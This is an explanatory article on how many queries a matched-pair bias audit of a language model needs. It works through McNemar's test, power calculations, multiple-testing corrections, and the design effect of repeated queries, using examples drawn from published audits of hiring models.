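# Sequential Testing and the Number of Queries Needed to Detect Subtle Bias in an Audit

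## What does a query-based bias audit measure?

A query-based bias audit tests an automated decision system from the outside by sending it inputs, recording its answers, and comparing how often two groups receive the favorable one. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés that had either distinctively white or distinctively Black names, and counted the callbacks. Researchers now apply the same kind of test to large language models, which many employers use to screen applications.

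An outside auditor can see only the model's answers, not its internal workings. Each query (one input and its answer) costs money, and the operator may also limit how many a customer can send in a day. The suspected favoritism often amounts to a few percentage points, too little to show up in a few dozen answers, so academic audits use many queries. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, submitted 48,048 applications to each of fourteen models to test for racial bias alone, and Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made 121,600 calls to each model they examined. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that such an audit needs dozens of matched résumés for each family of jobs, and that the auditor has to repeat it whenever the developer retrains the model. How far an auditor can reduce these numbers depends on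 which answers carry information about bias.

### Separate groups and matched pairs

The simplest design uses separate groups of inputs. The auditor sends 1,000 applications from members of group A and 1,000 different applications from members of group B, then subtracts one group's rate of favorable decisions from the other's. The difference is the gap, written Δ. But the applicants differ in more than their group. If the A applicants have slightly better degrees, a gap appears that isn't caused by favoritism. Even when the groups are equally good on average, random differences between the sampled applicants make the gap harder to measure. Gao and colleagues make this criticism of a 2023 audit by Veldanda and colleagues, which used real résumés that varied in education, experience and skills and found no detectable bias by race or gender.

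A matched pair removes most of that variation. The auditor writes two versions of one application that differ only in the attribute under test and sends both, which takes two queries. In the pairs that Gao and colleagues built, the two candidates had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and only the name differed. The model, in the role of a hiring manager, output "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

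If the system advances both versions of an application, or rejects both, the pair is concordant, meaning that changing the group did not change the decision. If the system advances the version from group A and rejects the one from group B, the pair is discordant in favor of A. If it does the opposite, the pair is discordant in favor of B. The discordance rate, ψ, is the share of all pairs that are discordant.

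Only discordant pairs carry evidence of favoritism, and a line of algebra shows why. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which both versions advance, *b* the share in which only the A version does, and *c* the share in which only the B version does. Group A's success rate is *a* + *b* and group B's is *a* + *c*. Subtracting,

Δ = (*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *c*) = *b* − *c*.

The pairs in which both advance cancel out, and the pairs in which both fail add no advances to either rate. These concordant pairs still affect the size of the gap because they are part of the total. If 65 discordant pairs go one way and 35 go the other, the gap is 3 points when the auditor sent 1,000 pairs and 30 points when the auditor sent 100. Some statistical tests also use concordant pairs. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared one such test with a much simpler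 one that uses only discordant pairs, and found the simpler test almost as good.

All this assumes that the two versions differ in only one respect, which is hard to arrange. A name can suggest class or age as well as race. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, found an apparent preference for more experienced candidates but traced most of it to how the résumés had been put together. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had one language model write the paired versions and a second check them for unintended differences. They dropped 42% of the attributes they had planned to test because of this check. Running more queries does not fix this kind of problem, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong effect more precise.

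### The running example

One imaginary audit serves for all the calculations from here on. A company uses a hiring assistant to decide which applicants to advance. The auditor sends it matched pairs of applications, one version from group A and one from group B. The assistant gives different decisions on 10% of the pairs (ψ = 10%) and favors group A by 3 percentage points (Δ = 3 points). In 1,000 pairs, which cost 2,000 queries, the expected results are these:

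| | B version advances | B version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A version advances** | 400 | 65 | 465 |
| **A version rejected** | 35 | 500 | 535 |
| **Total** | 435 | 565 | 1,000 |

The split of the 900 concordant pairs into 400 and 500 is arbitrary and doesn't affect the gap. The discordant counts, 65 and 35, follow from ψ and Δ because they must add up to 100 and differ by 30. So 65% of the discordant pairs favor group A, where a fair system would give 50%. In general, this share is ½ + Δ/(2ψ).

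The audit thus reduces to asking whether a coin that came up heads 65 times in 100 is fair. The table also shows the benefit of matching. With 2,000 queries and the success rates above, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about 2.2 points if the auditor uses separate groups, and by about 1.0 point with matched pairs. That is a large improvement when the true gap is 3 points.

### Favoritism and luck

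The null hypothesis is the claim an audit tries to refute, usually that the gap is zero. If it is true, each discordant pair is equally likely to favor A or B, but the pairs can still split unevenly by chance. With four discordant pairs, a fair system produces a split of 3 to 1 or worse, in either direction, 62.5% of the time. With 20, about what 200 matched pairs would yield in the running example, it favors group A in at least 13 (65%) roughly once in eight audits. With 100, it favors A in at least 65 less than once in 500 audits.

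An auditor therefore needs a rule for how lopsided a split must be before it counts as a finding, and any such rule can fail in two ways. The false positive rate, α, is the probability of reporting a bias when the null hypothesis is true. It is usually set at 5%, split into 2.5% for each direction. The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models for racial bias; if all fourteen had been fair and the tests independent, that chance would have been about 51%. When they applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, their findings for two models, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, were no longer significant.

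Power is the probability of detecting a bias that exists, and 80% is a common target. It is meaningful only for a stated size of bias, because an audit that almost always detects a 10-point gap may nearly always miss a 1-point gap. The smallest gap that an audit of a given size detects with the stated power is its minimum detectable effect. Readers need that figure to interpret an audit that found no bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no difference by patients' race or sex in either pain severity ratings or opioid decisions, but only the severity result rules out a bias large enough to matter. Severity ratings were equivalent to within one point across 24 model configurations and 50 clinical cases. The opioid comparison had only six usable cases, and its intervals could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

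The choice of test also affects both rates. Fagerland and colleagues reanalyzed a medical study of 21 children, each examined before and after a transplant, in which eight of the before-and-after pairs were discordant and split 7 to 1. One standard test gives a p-value of 0.034, which would be a finding at the 5% level, and another gives 0.070, which would not. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the null hypothesis is true. In their calculations, the stricter test's actual false positive rate never reached 4%, so an auditor who uses it needs more pairs than a 5% limit requires. They recommend the mid-*p* test, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. Its false positive rate stayed under 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined, and it needed almost as few pairs as the more lenient test.

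### How large the gaps are

"Subtle" in this field means a gap of a few points or less. Gao and colleagues report the discordant pairs for every model they tested, so it is possible to set real systems beside the running example:

| Comparison | Discordance rate | Gap | Share of discordant pairs for the favored group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | 10.5% | 5.8 points, toward women | 78% |
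| Llama-3.1-8B, race | 15.2% | 3.0 points, toward Black-coded names | 60% |
| *Running example* | *10%* | *3.0 points, toward group A* | *65%* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, gender | 10.4% | 2.1 points, toward women | 60% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 5.8% | 2.1 points, toward white-coded names | 68% |
| Gemma-4-31B, race | 2.3% | 0.7 points, toward Black-coded names | 65% |
| GPT-oss-120b, race | 11.7% | 0.2 points (within chance) | 51% |

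The running example falls among them and within the range of 1.5 to 6.0 points that Arcuschin and colleagues found. Gemma-4-31B has the same 65% tilt among its discordant pairs but less than a quarter of the gap, because changing the name rarely changed its decision. The direction of the gap also varies. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored white-coded names, while every later model either favored Black-coded names or showed no clear racial gap. An auditor who looked only for the historical pattern of favoring white-coded names would have missed most of these biases, which is a good reason to test in both directions.

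*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) audits bias outside hiring. It gave 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and swapped the nationalities of the person asking and the person affected. Average refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides differed by at most 1.7 points for any type of request. The paper's main measure of bias is the balance of the discordant pairs, (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are here the numbers of requests whose verdict moved toward refusal and away from it. The measure runs from −1 to +1 and always equals Δ/ψ. In the running example it would be (65 − 35)/100 = 0.30.

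Even a fair system rarely splits its discordant pairs exactly in half, so the absolute size of this balance is above zero without any bias. Martorell and colleagues subtracted the value expected from chance, and an average excess of 0.14 remained on the power-related requests. The excess disappeared when they swapped two neutral countries, as it should, because the countries' roles were arbitrary. A raw gap of under 2 points had hidden a consistent tilt in the minority of cases where nationality made any difference. The tilt was much stronger when the requester was described as an AI agent, with 71% to 76% of the changed verdicts going toward refusing it. An automated judge classified which answers were refusals, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of a sample of 60. If the judge's errors fall evenly on both sides, they add discordant pairs with no tilt and make a bias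 look weaker than it is.

Small gaps matter because these systems make so many decisions. In the running example, a 3-point gap means the assistant advances about 30 fewer of every 1,000 group B applicants than it would if they belonged to group A. Over a million such applications, that is about 30,000 people. A 3-point gap is also a larger relative difference when success is rare. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the gap was about 3.2 points, but only about 6.5% of applications with Black-coded names received a callback, so those with white-coded names received about 50% more callbacks. In the running example, group A's relative advantage is about 7%.

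Scale also matters when many employers rely on similar models, because an applicant whom one model rejects may be rejected everywhere. Bone and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. They also agreed with one another far more, and the share of applicants rejected consistently across models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of that agreement seems to have come from better judgment of skills and qualifications, but the rate of consistent rejection ranged from 12.2% in the least affected demographic group to 21.7% in the most affected, mainly because of age.

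### Bias as a description

A measured gap describes how a system behaves, and whether the gap is unfair is a separate judgment that can't be made from the statistics alone. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the input, and leave users of their method to decide which shifts are objectionable. A preference for formal writing in a loan application, for example, may or may not be defensible. Martorell and colleagues likewise do not claim that models should be unbiased in every way, and note that one could want models to be more reluctant to help AI agents gain power. Gao and colleagues are stricter about hiring, where they hold that systematically favoring either race or either sex fails the requirement of equal treatment. The law may set a different standard, such as permitting gaps up to some limit.

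Names can affect individual decisions even when an audit finds a gap of zero between groups. In the race audit, GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs, with 1,421 favoring one group and 1,382 favoring the other. Some of these differences may be noise, since hosted models do not always repeat an answer exactly, even at their most predictable setting. But if the name caused many of them, the model was deciding individual applications on grounds that no employer could defend, and the audit would still report no favoritism between the groups because the differences canceled out.

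## How many queries does a fixed-size audit need?

In a fixed-size audit, the auditor decides in advance how many queries to send, sends them all, and tests the result once. The right number depends on the false positive rate, the power, the smallest gap worth detecting, and how much the measured gap varies by chance. The auditor chooses the first three and has to estimate the last.

### Separate groups

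Suppose the auditor sends *n* applications from group A and *n* different ones from group B, and the system advances a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other. A single decision, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). The variances of independent decisions add up, and averaging over *n* decisions divides the variance by *n*. The measured gap therefore has a standard error, or typical chance error, of

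SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

In a large audit, the measured gap follows a bell curve around the true gap. If the true gap is zero, the measured gap lands more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, so the auditor reports a bias when it lands that far from zero. Statisticians write the multiplier 1.96 as z_α/2.

A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would still be too small to detect reliably, because the measured gap would fall short of the threshold half the time. For 80% power, the true gap has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond the threshold. This second multiplier is z_β. The requirement is therefore Δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × SE, and solving for *n* gives

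n per group ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ².

The squared term is about 7.85. With approval rates of 50% and 53%, the bracketed term is 0.4991 and Δ² is 0.0009, so the audit needs about 4,350 applications in each group, or 8,700 queries. The success rates in the running example, 43.5% and 46.5%, give almost the same answer, about 4,310 per group.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair scores +1 if only the A version advances, −1 if only the B version does, and 0 if the system treats both alike. The average score is the gap, Δ. The average squared score is the discordance rate, ψ, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance of a pair's score is the average square minus the square of the average, or ψ − Δ². In a fair system, Δ is zero, so the variance is ψ.

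The threshold for a finding depends on the variance in a fair system, and the extra margin for power depends on the variance in the biased one:

Δ = z_α/2·√(ψ/n) + z_β·√((ψ − Δ²)/n).

Multiplying by √n, dividing by Δ and squaring gives the number of pairs:

n ≈ (z_α/2·√ψ + z_β·√(ψ − Δ²))² / Δ².

In the running example this is (1.96 × 0.3162 + 0.842 × 0.3148)² / 0.0009, or about 870 pairs. That is 1,740 queries, a fifth of what separate groups require. R. J. Connor published the formula in 1987, and the statistics package Stata uses it in its *power pairedproportions* command.

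The formula is based on McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The auditor squares the difference between the two discordant counts and divides by their sum. For the 65 and 35 discordant pairs expected in 1,000, the result is 30²/100 = 9, well above the 5% cutoff of 3.84 (1.96²).

Other published formulas give slightly different numbers. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, compared four methods on the same planning problems. For one design with 20% discordance, the answers ranged from 763 to 814 pairs. They regard none of the methods as correct and advise planning for the higher figures. One of the four, Miettinen's, amounts to dividing the number of discordant pairs the test needs by ψ. Detecting a 65% tilt takes about 85 discordant pairs, so at 10% discordance this method gives about 850 pairs. Connor's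 formula gives 870 because it allows for variation in the number of discordant pairs between audits.

The version of the test matters about as much. The mid-*p* test that Fagerland and colleagues recommend needed at most three more pairs than the standard McNemar test, averaged over their scenarios. The stricter exact test would need about 65 more pairs in the running example.

### When pairing saves little

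Pairing saves queries here because the assistant rarely changes its decision when the group changes. Two unmatched applications, one from each group, contribute a variance of about 0.50 to the comparison, while a matched pair contributes only 0.10. In general, pairing divides the required number of queries by roughly 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two decisions in a pair. In the running example, ρ is about 0.80, so pairing divides the number by about 5.

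The reduction is often smaller. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 comparisons between language models that had answered the same test questions, and found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). Two different models disagree more often than one model does when it reads nearly the same résumé twice, so a bias audit can expect a reduction toward the upper end of that range. Power depends strongly on the correlation within pairs. In an example from Stata's documentation, with 100 pairs and a gap of about 10 points, power is 35% at a correlation of 0.2 and 87% at 0.8.

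If the two decisions are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of queries needed, and if they tend to go opposite ways, pairing increases it. In *To Match or Not to Match?*, Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2018) calculated sample sizes for audits of human employers, using a 5-point gap and 90% power. Matched designs needed 603 pairs when 15% of pairs were discordant and 1,035 when 25% were. At 55% they needed 2,305 pairs, while separate groups never needed more than about 2,100 applications each. A system that answers almost at random would produce discordance this high.

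When success is rare, pairing may not reduce the number of queries, even if the discordance rate is low. Suppose the hiring assistant advanced only 6.5% of group A applications and 3.5% of group B applications, and never advanced both versions of the same application. The gap would still be 3 points, the discordance rate would still be 10%, and the audit would still need 870 pairs. But separate groups would now need only about 825 applications each, because decisions vary little when almost all of them are "no". An auditor should therefore compare ψ with p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) before assuming that pairing needs fewer queries.

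Lahey and Beasley (2018), in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, warn that a human employer who sees both versions may compare them directly and discriminate less than usual. An auditor of an AI system can usually avoid this by sending the two versions in separate sessions.

An auditor also loses the benefit of matching by analyzing the pairs as separate groups. Arcuschin and colleagues tested for bias with McNemar's test for paired data, but calculated their confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values for the gap) with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for independent groups. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value below one in a million. The published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while one that used the pairing would run from roughly 2 to 5. This mismatch probably explains why 17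 of the 52 biases they detected have intervals that include zero.

### Small gaps and the inverse-square law

Both formulas have Δ² in the denominator, so halving the gap Δ requires about four times as many pairs. This table gives the number of matched pairs needed for 80% power at the 5% level. Each pair takes two queries.

| Gap to detect | ψ = 5% | ψ = 10% | ψ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 point** | 3,923 | 7,847 | 15,696 |
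| **2 points** | 979 | 1,960 | 3,923 |
| **3 points** | 434 | 870 | 1,742 |
| **5 points** | 155 | 312 | 626 |

If the hiring assistant favored group A by 1 point instead of 3, the audit would need about 7,850 pairs, or 15,700 queries. Raising the power adds far fewer pairs. To detect the 3-point gap with 90% power, the auditor needs about 1,160 pairs, a third more than for 80%. The formula is least reliable in the bottom-left cell, where the auditor would expect only about eight discordant pairs, all favoring the same group. For numbers that small, it is better to calculate the power directly from the binomial distribution.

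Across each row, the number of pairs needed rises in proportion to ψ. A system with few discordant pairs can still be hard to audit, because its gap is usually small too. Detecting Gemma-4-31B's 0.7-point racial gap would take about 3,700 pairs, more than four times as many as in the running example. The tilt is the same, so the test again needs about 85 discordant pairs, but only 2.3% of that model's pairs are discordant.

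Often the budget is fixed and the auditor wants to know what it can detect. Since Δ² is small compared with ψ, the formula simplifies and can be turned around to give the minimum detectable effect:

Minimum detectable effect ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)·√(ψ/n) ≈ 2.80·√(ψ/n).

At 10% discordance, an audit of 1,000 queries (500 pairs) can detect a gap of about 4.0 points, one of 2,000 queries a gap of 2.8 points, and one of 20,000 queries a gap of 0.9 points. With 200 queries, an auditor could reliably detect only a gap of about 9 points or more, which would require nearly every discordant pair to favor the same group.

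The minimum detectable effect depends on ψ as well as on *n*, so it can differ between two comparisons of the same size. For this reason, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, reports it separately for every comparison. One kind of change to the systems altered few answers, with discordance rates of 2.5% to 7.5%. The study therefore treats a 3.0-point gain from that change as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another change that altered more answers, although the number of questions was the same.

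### The price of testing many attributes

Auditors usually test more than one attribute. If they test 50 independent attributes, each at a false positive rate of 0.05, an audit of a fair system would produce at least one false positive about 92% of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at or below 5% by dividing the false positive rate for each test by the number of tests, here 0.05/50 = 0.001. It works even when the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities.

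A threshold of 0.001 raises z_α/2 from 1.96 to 3.29, so the running example needs about 1,900 pairs instead of 870. If every attribute requires its own pairs, the whole audit takes about 190,000 queries, compared with 87,000 without the correction. An auditor who planned for 870 pairs per attribute and applied the correction only afterwards would detect a 3-point gap 31% of the time.

With a correction for multiple tests, the number of pairs needed per attribute grows slowly as attributes are added. Ten attributes require about 1,480 pairs each, and 1,000 attributes require about 2,660 each. A broad audit needs many queries mainly because it tests many attributes, and the stricter threshold roughly doubles or triples the total. The auditor has to divide the significance threshold by the number of attributes tested, including any left out of the final report.

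Arcuschin and colleagues, who tested in stages, typically examined 30 to 190 attributes per model. They calculate that with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and a corrected threshold near 0.001, their method could detect gaps of about 4 to 5 points. The median bias they found was 3.1 points. Part of the difference comes from their assumption of 20% discordance, the top of the range they observed. At 10%, 1,600 pairs would be enough to detect a gap of about 3.3 points. Even so, many of the biases they found are near or below the smallest size the audit could reliably detect, so it probably missed others of similar size. They acknowledge that their conservative thresholds have this effect.

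*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited language models that stood in for human survey respondents, and its small sample mattered more than its correction for multiple comparisons. It used 100 pairs per comparison and the Holm–Bonferroni method, which applies the full correction to the smallest p-value and gradually relaxes it for the others. The smallest detectable shift was 0.28 standard deviations without the correction and up to 0.50 with it. Changing a respondent's stated education shifted the answers by 0.59 standard deviations, which the audit could detect either way. Changing the gender shifted them by 0.12, which would take about 545 pairs to detect even without a correction. The study therefore treats the gender result only as an indication of direction.

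### Guessing the gap and the discordance rate

The formula requires values for Δ and ψ, which the auditor doesn't know before the audit. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits on ψ for paired medical tests that also apply here. ψ can't be smaller than Δ, and it can't exceed the rate at which two unrelated decisions would disagree unless the decisions tend to go opposite ways, which is unlikely when one system reads nearly the same application twice. With the success rates of the running example, ψ could be anywhere from 3% to about 50%, so the audit could need between 260 and 4,320 pairs.

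A wrong guess can cost the auditor most of the planned power or half the budget. Suppose the auditor sends 870 pairs, having assumed a 3-point gap and 10% discordance:

| True values | Actual power | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Gap 3 points, ψ = 10% (as assumed) | 80% | 870 |
| Gap 2 points, ψ = 10% | 46% | 1,960 |
| Gap 1 point, ψ = 10% | 15% | 7,847 |
| Gap 3 points, ψ = 20% | 51% | 1,742 |
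| Gap 3 points, ψ = 5% | 98% | 434 |

In the last case the audit succeeds but uses twice as many queries as it needed.

A small pilot run helps estimate ψ, the rate of discordant pairs. If 10 of 100 pilot pairs are discordant, the true rate plausibly lies between about 5% and 18%, which narrows the number of pairs needed to detect a 3-point gap to between 425 and 1,530. A cautious auditor would plan for the upper part of that range. The pilot pairs can also count toward the final test, provided the auditor looks only at how many are discordant and not at which group they favor. In a fair system, each discordant pair is equally likely to favor either group, however many there are, so using their number to choose the sample size doesn't raise the false positive rate.

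Estimating the gap from a pilot is much riskier. Lahey and Beasley recommend taking the effect size from a pilot when possible, which can work for the large gaps found in some audits of human employers. But in the running example, a pilot of 100 matched pairs estimates the gap with a standard error of about 3.1 points, as large as the 3-point gap itself. The pilot could easily show a gap of 6 points, and an auditor who believed it would plan for only 216 pairs and have less than a 30% chance of detecting the true gap. If the pilot showed no gap, the auditor might abandon the audit.

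A safer way to choose the gap is to ask what size of bias would matter, which Lahey and Beasley also suggest when there is no earlier research. If a 1-point gap would affect thousands of applicants, the audit should be large enough to detect 1 point, whatever the auditor expects to find. If only gaps above 3 points would lead to any action, there is little reason to test 7,850 pairs. The calculation also assumes that every pair provides independent evidence, so an auditor who reuses the same few résumés needs more pairs than the formula gives.

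### Null results from underpowered audits

Suppose an auditor can run only 500 queries for the running example. With 250 pairs, the power to detect the 3-point gap is about 32%, so roughly two out of three such audits would find no significant bias. An audit of a fair system would give the same result 95% of the time. This null result is only about 1.4 times as likely from a fair system as from the biased one, so it is weak evidence that the system is fair. With 870 pairs, a null result would be almost five times as likely from a fair system.

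Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, reach the same conclusion for a different kind of audit, which looks for demographic information in a model's internal activity. They derive a threshold below which no test of a given size can reliably distinguish a biased model from chance, and argue that a null result below it should be reported as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

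Treating low power as evidence that a bias exists is equally wrong. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) studied whether gender bias in a language model carries over into essays that students write with its help. With about 20 essays per gender in each condition, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations. Essays written with a neutral model differed by 0.22 standard deviations, and the paper attributes the lack of significance to insufficient power rather than to an absence of bias. The data can't distinguish between those explanations. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 325 essays per gender.

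A null result from a large audit is much more informative than one from a small audit. Gao and colleagues found no clear racial gap for GPT-oss-120b in an audit large enough to detect a gap of about 0.6 points with 80% power. A racial gap as large as the one in the running example is therefore very unlikely for that model on those applications.

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power* explains that an underpowered study that reaches significance probably overestimates the effect. Suppose the auditor of the hiring assistant sends only 100 pairs and ten are discordant. The result is significant only if they split 9 to 1 or 10 to 0, so any significant gap the auditor reports will be at least 8 points when the true gap is 3. About one in seven audits of this size would find a significant bias, and some of those would name the wrong group as the favored one.

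## When do repeated queries count as new evidence?

The sample-size formulas assume that every matched pair is a fresh draw from all the applications the system might face. But auditors often write a limited number of applications and send each one many times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. How much evidence the extra answers add depends on why the answers vary.

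### Two sources of variation

A language model writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of likely candidates. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. The hiring assistant may therefore advance a borderline application on one attempt and reject it on the next.

The answers also vary because the prompts differ. The assistant might favor group A for construction jobs, group B for nursing jobs, and neither group for most others. A scenario is one application together with its job advertisement. Each scenario has its own gap, which unlimited repeats would reveal, and the audit's target is the average gap over all scenarios.

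Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources with the law of total variance: the variance of a single score is the variance between questions plus the average variance within a question. For matched pairs scored +1, 0 or −1, write these as σ_b² and σ_w². If the auditor sends *m* repeats of each of *N* scenarios, the variance of the measured gap is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / N.

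Repeating a query shrinks only the second term. An auditor who sends one matched pair 1,000 times learns almost exactly how the assistant treats that application. But *N* is still 1, so the between-scenario term does not shrink, and another application could show a quite different gap.

Repeated queries count fully as new evidence if the claim is only about the prompts tested. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. When they treated all the runs as independent, the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so most repeats gave the same result as the first run. A hiring audit nearly always makes a claim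 about new prompts, because future applicants will send different résumés.

### The design effect

The correlation between repeats of the same scenario is ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²), the share of the variance that lies between scenarios. (In the previous section, ρ stood for the correlation between the two decisions in a pair.) Dividing the variance above by the variance that *Nm* independent pairs would have gives the design effect:

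Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced this correction in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent pairs that would provide as much information as the actual sample.

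Suppose the auditor of the hiring assistant sends 2,000 matched pairs, with 100 scenarios repeated 20 times each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 pairs give about as much information as 300 independent pairs. Two thousand independent pairs would detect the 3-point gap 99% of the time, but the correlated pairs detect it only about 37% of the time. An auditor who ignores the correlation understates the standard error by a factor of √6.7, or about 2.6. If the assistant were fair on average, that auditor would wrongly find bias about 45% of the time using a nominal 5% test.

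As the number of repeats *m* grows, the effective sample size per scenario approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.3 one scenario counts as at most about 3.3 independent pairs, even after 1,000 repeats. The limit can be much lower. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times on one benchmark, and the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

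*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports an audit in which four models were asked to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers. Each of the 120 prompts received 20 answers, five from each model. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. On nine questions asked in both English and a local language, the models named a person in 36.7% of the English answers and 15.6% of the local-language answers. If the 360 answers to these questions were treated as independent, the p-value for this difference would be about 5 in a million. With the correction for clustering, it is 0.074, because there were only nine questions.

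Similar scenarios can be correlated even if the auditor never repeats one exactly. Miller found that standard errors on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled once the calculation accounted for shared passages. An auditor who makes 20 near-copies of one résumé by changing the job title should expect the same problem. Clustered standard errors, the usual correction, need enough clusters to work. *GYROval* (2026) puts the minimum at about 50 and gives a false positive rate of 8% to 12% for a nominal 5% test with 11 to 20 clusters.

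The size of ρ depends on what the auditor measures. It is often high for single answers, for which Zhou and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.95. It should be lower for matched pairs, because much of the variation between scenarios cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the random variation within questions was usually larger than the variation between questions, which implies a ρ below 0.5. The figures for MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, imply a value below 0.2. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Wang compared different models, whereas a bias audit compares two versions of a prompt. An auditor can estimate ρ directly from a pilot with two or three repeats per scenario, provided they calculate it from the pair scores and not from the separate decisions.

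### Splitting a budget between scenarios and repeats

If new scenarios take no effort to write, the auditor should send each one once. With the total number of pairs fixed at T = Nm, the variance of the measured gap is (mσ_b² + σ_w²)/T, which is smallest at m = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) and *CyclicJudge* (2026) both derive this result. *CyclicJudge* adds that once the auditor has used every scenario, any remaining budget should go to repeats.

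But good scenarios do cost something, because someone has to write each one and check that its two versions differ only in the group. Let a new scenario cost c_s and each run of a matched pair cost c_r. A budget *B* then pays for N = B/(c_s + m·c_r) scenarios, and the variance becomes

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m)(c_s + m·c_r) / B.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on *m*: m·σ_b²·c_r, which grows with more repeats, and σ_w²·c_s/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of repeats is

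m* = √( (σ_w²/σ_b²) × (c_s/c_r) ) = √( ((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (c_s/c_r) ).

Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule for programming tests. If ρ = 0.3 and a scenario costs ten times as much as running a pair once, m* is about 4.8. The table shows the options for the running example, which needs the equivalent of 870 independent pairs. Costs are given as multiples of the cost of running one pair.

| Repeats per scenario | Scenarios needed | Pairs sent | Cost if scenarios are free | Cost if a scenario costs 10 |
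|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | 870 | 870 | 9,570 |
| 2 | 566 | 1,132 | 1,132 | 6,792 |
| 5 | 383 | 1,915 | 1,915 | 5,745 |
| 10 | 322 | 3,220 | 3,220 | 6,440 |
| 20 | 292 | 5,840 | 5,840 | 8,760 |

Five repeats cut the cost by 40% compared with one, and any number from two to ten comes fairly close to the best result, so an auditor can choose the number of repeats well without a precise estimate of ρ. But reaching 80% power takes at least 261 scenarios (870 × 0.3) however many repeats the auditor sends, so the audit with 100 scenarios could not have reached it.

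### The Dice Roll study

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of brand recommendations, gives the most detailed published guidance on repeats. Żatuchin reanalyzed five earlier studies in which models answered the same questions 5 to 40 times, about 190,000 observations in all, and simulated how many runs an audit needs. The simulations compared how many brands one model named in response to two versions of one prompt, such as a request for a gift for a husband and for a wife. The effect size is Cliff's δ, the probability that a random answer to one version names more brands than a random answer to the other, minus the probability that it names fewer.

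| Effect size (Cliff's δ) | Power with 5 runs per version | Power with 10 runs | Runs per version for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.147) | 1–5% | 7–8% | more than 40 |
| Medium (0.33) | 5–10% | 22–32% | 30 or more |
| Large (0.474) | 15–19% | 43–63% | 15–25 |
| Very large (0.60) | 28–32% | 66–86% | 10–15 |

Several published audits used five runs, which is too few to reliably detect even a very large effect on a single prompt. An auditor who runs one prompt 40 times has still tested only that prompt.

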